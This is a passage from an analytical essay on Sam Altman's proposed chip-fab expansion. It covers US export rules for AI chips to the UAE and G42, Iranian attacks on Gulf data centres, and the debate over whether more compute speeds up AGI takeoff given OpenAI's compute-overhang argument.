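In July 2026 the Commerce Department gave up most of that control. Its new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), allows the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle, may do the same in the UAE. The department also said it would look favourably on licence applications involving MGX. Other companies in the UAE still need licences.

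Under the rule, companies on the approved list will also make fewer mandatory filings for investment review when they invest in American businesses, according to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden.

The department's stated reason was the two countries' military and commercial ties, including Emirati help in the war with Iran. It also said it has an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion. Warren doubted that this was the whole explanation. In an August letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), she cited reports that the administration had overruled Commerce staff who warned that the technology could reach China. She noted that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the international groups that coordinate export controls.

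Warren also cited reports that Emirati entities with ties to Tahnoun had invested $500 million in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The timing is a good reason for Congress to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the investment bought the rule. The administration had other reasons to reward the UAE, including its support during the war.

The loss of oversight matters whatever the motive was. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) points out that the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres were conditions of the export licences. Those conditions no longer apply where no licence is needed. The rule keeps separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users, so G42 still can't lawfully supply anyone it likes. But the department will find it harder to notice breaches if it no longer examines sales in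 advance. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has argued that the change will strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary "inaccurate" (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

G42's access expires on 6 April 2027 unless the company has become American or obtained a new approval by then. In September 2026 G42 was in early talks about bringing in an American majority owner or creating a new company in the United States but had not decided, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). An American owner would give Washington more authority over the company, though the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

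### Power for the campus

On 17 November 2026, IT Business Net still described the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned campus, as due in 2026. OpenAI has meanwhile become more involved in Abu Dhabi, signing agreements on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region are also reportedly discussing joining a new financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

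The argument about spare electricity is much stronger for these first buildings than for the whole project. Running non-stop, the first phase would use about 2.1 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.2% of the UAE's demand in 2025, by IT Business Net's estimate. The full 5 gigawatts would use nearly 52 terawatt-hours, or 30%. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, puts the share at a quarter, which is about what the chips would draw without cooling and other overheads. Either way, the UAE would probably have to build a lot of new generating capacity, as the United States would for a project that size. The UAE's advantage would then depend on how fast and cheaply it could build.

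### The war with Iran

In 2024, critics worried mostly about China gaining access to Gulf facilities and paid little attention to the risk that the facilities would be bombed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Just Security reported that Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

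Stargate UAE was also under threat. In April Iran's armed forces released a video showing a map of the site's supposed location with the warning "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two of Reuters' sources said the location was correct. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed and which Iran has attacked during the war.

Emirati officials have since been revising the plan for the campus. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead in Abu Dhabi with extra protection, while the rest will probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, drone and missile interceptors, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned. According to Just Security, satellite images also suggest that construction has continued, although the war has almost certainly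 slowed it.

The writers estimate that before the war it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States. They then assume a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year, or $150 million a year for a $30 billion cluster. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The result depends on how long the war lasts, but the assumptions are not extreme for a place that has already come under missile attack.

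American operators were supposed to make Gulf data centres safer from China, but they do nothing to protect the buildings from Iran and may make them more attractive targets. Spreading the campus across the country would help, because a cloud company can move some of its work when one site fails. Chip production would be much harder to move, and a fab would take years to replace.

Gulf data centres went ahead, but there is no sign that any of the Gulf fabs in Altman's plan did. The 2025 agreement was for data centres, and the July 2026 rule mentions equipment for packaging chips, a later step than making them. Emirati money is going into fabs through GlobalFoundries, a UAE-backed chipmaker. The company is to run two plants under a $21 billion deal between the United States and Japan, in which the US government will also increase its stake in the company (Fitzgerald (2026), in *UAE-backed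 GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*). But GlobalFoundries makes older types of chip, not the advanced processors that Altman wanted.

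## Whether more chips make AI more dangerous

Officials in Washington worried about who would get the new chips, while people concerned about the safety of advanced AI objected to anyone expanding the supply so quickly. These critics also accused Altman of contradicting himself, because a year earlier he had defended OpenAI's haste by arguing that a large reserve of unused computing power would be dangerous.

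### Altman's case for building AGI soon

OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Altman (2023) wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company would operate as if the risks were existential. He still wanted AGI early, and said that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, meaning a slow transition from the first AGI to far more capable systems. He wrote that an early start made a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang".

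A compute overhang is compute that already exists but that nobody is yet using for the most capable AI. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A slower takeoff is safer, because people have more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.
2. An overhang makes takeoff faster, because developers can expand the first AGI using computers that already exist.
3. The overhang grows with time, as chips become cheaper and more plentiful.
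4. So it is safer to build AGI sooner.

If the largest training run uses a tenth of the compute its developer could obtain, the developer can follow good results with a run ten times as large without waiting for new chips. If the run already uses nearly all of that compute, the next one can grow only as fast as the supply. When supply doubles every 18 months, a tenfold increase takes about five years.

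Waiting could make the overhang very large. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, it falls by a factor of 256 in 20 years, and hardware that costs $7 trillion now would cost about $27 billion. A company that worked out how to build AGI then could scale it up enormously within months.

The last step is the weak point, because building AGI sooner also leaves less time to prepare for it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose an AGI built in 2030 would take two years to become vastly more capable, and one built in 2035 would take six months. Building it in 2030 would give up five years of preparation for an extra 18 months of takeoff. That could still be a good trade, because researchers may learn more from systems close to AGI than from today's, and governments tend to regulate things that already exist.

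*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, argues that people who warn about overhangs often don't make clear what they are claiming. The possibilities it lists include that an overhang makes a pause less helpful than it looks and, more strongly, that it makes a pause harmful. In the example, a five-year delay puts off the far more capable AI by only three and a half years, so the delay is less helpful than it looks. Altman's argument requires the delay to be harmful, which is true only if the time during takeoff is worth much more than the time before it.

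### Why critics saw a contradiction

The day after the Wall Street Journal's story, the journalist Garrison Lovely compared the chip plan with Altman's essay in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. If the first AGI needs nearly all the compute anyone can assemble, a shortage of chips will slow further progress, and Altman now proposed to end that shortage. Many people in AI safety think more compute would bring AGI closer and speed up the takeoff, leaving less time for safety work before and after AGI.

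The plan could speed up AI growth even if no chip sat idle. If the new fabs cut the doubling time for compute from 18 months to nine, supply would grow about a hundredfold in five years instead of tenfold. A developer that used every chip as soon as it arrived would have no overhang of unused compute, but its AI could still grow ten times as much over those five years.

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, understood the overhang argument to mean that developers should push AI as far as current chips allow, because after that it can grow no faster than the chip supply, "which naturally grows pretty slowly". But Altman was now asking for money to make the supply grow much faster. Alexander preferred slower growth, with no single company in charge, because it would leave more time to prepare. He concluded that OpenAI was sincerely interested in safety, but only where it didn't interfere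 with scaling up as fast as possible.

Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher: "The entire justification for OpenAI's strategy is invalidated by this move." A commenter quoted the passage under the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Lovely's post, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*. Mowshowitz allowed for misunderstandings in the reporting, but he argued that nobody can try to raise hardware investment by orders of magnitude and also cite the danger of an overhang as a reason to hurry.

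A possible defence comes from elsewhere in Altman's essay, where he wrote that safety and capability often advance together because OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is plausible for research on models, since researchers learn how the models behave, but people don't learn that by building a fab. As Lovely put it, cheaper compute "speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding".

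The critics were right that the plan is inconsistent with the essay, but it is less clear what to conclude about Altman. One of the first readers to comment on the essay suspected that Altman was using the overhang argument to rationalise something he wanted to do anyway, and the chip plan makes that suspicion more reasonable. Altman may instead have changed his mind about overhangs, and Lovely ended by inviting him to say so.

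Lovely also guessed that the chip plans had increased tension with OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 before he returned a few days later. Two of the directors who voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had reviewed drafts of the essay, so they knew its argument, but this isn't evidence that the chip plans affected their votes.

### Replies to the critics

Some readers who discussed Lovely's post online thought the plan would make takeoff slower, or at least no more dangerous. One said chips don't pile up if developers use them as soon as they are made. He compared an overhang to filling a rocket's fuel tanks with high explosives, and the plan to giving the rocket bigger engines.

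He was right that the plan wouldn't necessarily leave chips idle, but a busy chip can still be part of an overhang. Suppose a company uses a tenth of its chips for training and the rest to answer customers. None of its chips are idle, but it could suspend its services and train on ten times as much compute. It could also use those chips to run many copies of its new AGI as researchers. The company might hesitate because losing customers would be expensive, but it wouldn't have to wait for a new chip factory.

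The same reader, who works on AI hardware, added that chips designed for today's models might not run a very different kind of AI. One of the critics answered that fab owners will make whatever sells best, and that extra capacity would make more flexible chips cheaper too. This seems right to me only if fabs stay adaptable, but they usually outlast several generations of chip designs.

Another defence was that steady growth lets developers find problems in each slightly larger model before they build the next. This supports Altman's preference for a gradual takeoff. But how much developers can learn depends on the time between models as well as the increase in size. With a nine-month doubling time, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years instead of five. Steady growth is better than a sudden release of stored-up compute, but it doesn't follow that steady growth should be fast.

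One reader also suggested that an AGI would find fewer weaknesses to exploit if most people already had powerful AI of their own. That is a reason to spread today's AI widely, which does take chips. The argument is that society would be better protected, and it leaves open whether takeoff would be slower. The same reader had also claimed that pushing all technology forward makes us safer, and later conceded that he might have got carried away.

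The same reader thought that any fabs that got built would have been built anyway. If so, the plan would have made little difference to safety. But TSMC turned down the 36 fabs and has since expanded at its own pace, so Altman's money would probably have added at least some capacity.

The most useful rejoinder was a pair of thought experiments. If a century of technical and economic progress happened overnight, the world would have extremely powerful AI tomorrow, after the fastest takeoff possible, so speeding up progress can't always make takeoff slower. If everyone instead slept for 20 years and then carried on as before, AGI would arrive 20 years later, but its takeoff would be no faster. The effect on takeoff therefore depends on which ingredient is limiting AI, and whether people speed up that one or the others. If chips are the limit, a slow takeoff requires them to stay scarce while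 everything else advances.

I can see one defense of the plan on Altman's own terms, based on money instead of chips, but it doesn't account for how long fabs take to build. The arrival of AGI would probably set off a rush to build fabs, and the rush would be smaller if the world already had many. There is certainly room for a rush. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes a "fab capex" overhang, meaning that fabs cost very little compared with what people will pay for AI hardware. One year of Nvidia's revenue nearly matched 25 years of combined research spending and capital investment by the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment. But new fabs would still take years to build, and building them in advance would remove a delay that would slow a takeoff.

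A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum offered a simpler explanation, that Altman thinks faster AI is good. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept some risk so that those people live to enjoy the benefits. Another commenter doubted that ordinary people would accept, say, a 7% chance of extinction to get the benefits slightly sooner. The first commenter's defence doesn't need the overhang argument, because it gives a reason to hurry even if takeoff is fast.

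### Compute since 2024

Compute is now scarce, so the developers do not have idle chips. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), demand was growing faster than supply in the second quarter of 2026, and AI companies were tightening limits on customer usage. The main cause was AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request. Rents for four-year-old H100 chips had been falling but had begun to rise sharply.

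Meanwhile, Second Thoughts reports that installed AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Over five years, that would be about a 380-fold increase, compared with the tenfold that Alexander assumed. The two figures measure different things, since his was for all the world's computers. Still, the supply of chips available to AI developers has grown much faster than the pace he thought a gradual takeoff depended on.

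They could grow this fast because manufacturers already had the factories. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the industry was making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories can switch to new designs fairly easily. Switching production to AI chips helped increase the world's AI computing capacity a thousandfold from the beginning of 2022. This was also an overhang, but of factories instead of finished chips. Building ChatGPT early used some of it up, as Altman's argument would suggest, but it also gave manufacturers the reason to switch.

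That reserve is now shrinking. Second Thoughts cites a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. After that, AI compute could no longer grow at its current rate, because manufacturers would have little other production left to convert. More of the growth would have to come from new fabs, better chips and more efficient software. Altman's fabs would have eased this limit at about the time it was expected to take effect. If AGI arrives around then, the critics' objection is stronger than it was in 2024, when manufacturers still had plenty of other production to convert.

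In a later comment on his post, Lovely wrote that it had "aged quite well", noting that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The deals are good evidence that worry about an overhang did not stop OpenAI from seeking as much compute as it could get. They are weaker evidence on whether Altman's fabs would have sped up takeoff, because none of the main deals was for a fab.

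The effect of more chip factories also depends on how far AI can improve without more hardware. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen once AI can do AI research by itself. Better algorithms would make the AI better at research, so it would find still better algorithms. This loop might take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years on existing chips. Forethought considers a shortage of compute the best objection to this scenario, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

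If that objection is correct, the speed of takeoff will depend largely on the number of chips, and Altman's fabs would have made it faster. If it is wrong, takeoff could be fast even with today's supply, and the fabs would matter less. Altman's 2023 argument has some force in that second case, because having fewer chips when AI takes over the research would mean fewer copies of the AI to do it. But a programme to build more chips would increase that number.

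OpenAI has since come to expect AGI to arrive through steady, incremental progress instead of in one dramatic moment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. It may expect this partly because it releases models early and often. If progress will be gradual anyway, avoiding a sudden jump is a weaker reason to hurry. Altman also wrote in his essay that he expected even a transition that began slowly "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages".

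### Competition between companies and countries

Altman's essay also said that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early. He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that there were still only a few leading companies, which could agree on precautions more easily than a larger group could. That would help only if they used the opportunity. Lovely thought the claim was far from obvious, and the reader who suspected a rationalisation also objected that the release of ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

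Cheap chips would make coordination harder. In a note to the essay, Altman considered it lucky that AGI seemed to need huge amounts of compute, because "the world will know who is working on it". He also suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. Identifying developers and agreeing on limits are both easier when only a few companies can get enough chips. If many more could, someone would have to watch all of them, and each would have more reason to fear that another would break the agreement.

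On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter speculated that Altman wanted a larger lead for OpenAI so that it would have more control at the decisive moments. A company with a long lead can stop to fix a safety problem without being overtaken. But OpenAI would need chips that its competitors couldn't get, and another commenter pointed out that Altman wasn't proposing that. The reported plan was for fabs that would also sell to other companies.

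However, a chip shortage also creates a race, as companies try to reserve chips and data centres before their rivals do. Second Thoughts argues that Altman's earlier pursuit of data-centre deals may now give OpenAI an important advantage, and cites an estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. More chips would make this race less intense, but companies would still compete to have the best model, and that competition gives them a reason to cut corners on safety.

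The effect of more chips on competition between countries depends on who gets them. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which puts its models about seven months ahead. Liang Wenfeng, head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If American companies received most of the additional chips, the United States might extend its lead and have more room to slow down. But China might respond by trying harder to catch up.

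If the chips were spread widely, the lead would probably shrink and more countries could compete. In the week after the $7 trillion story, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that every nation should build its own large language models, which he called "sovereign AI". Wright (2024), in *Sam Altman's Big, Bad Idea*, observed that this would also make Huang richer. Altman's network of fabs would have made it easier to supply chips for sovereign AI, and the United States would have had to rely mostly on export controls to keep them from countries it regards as rivals.
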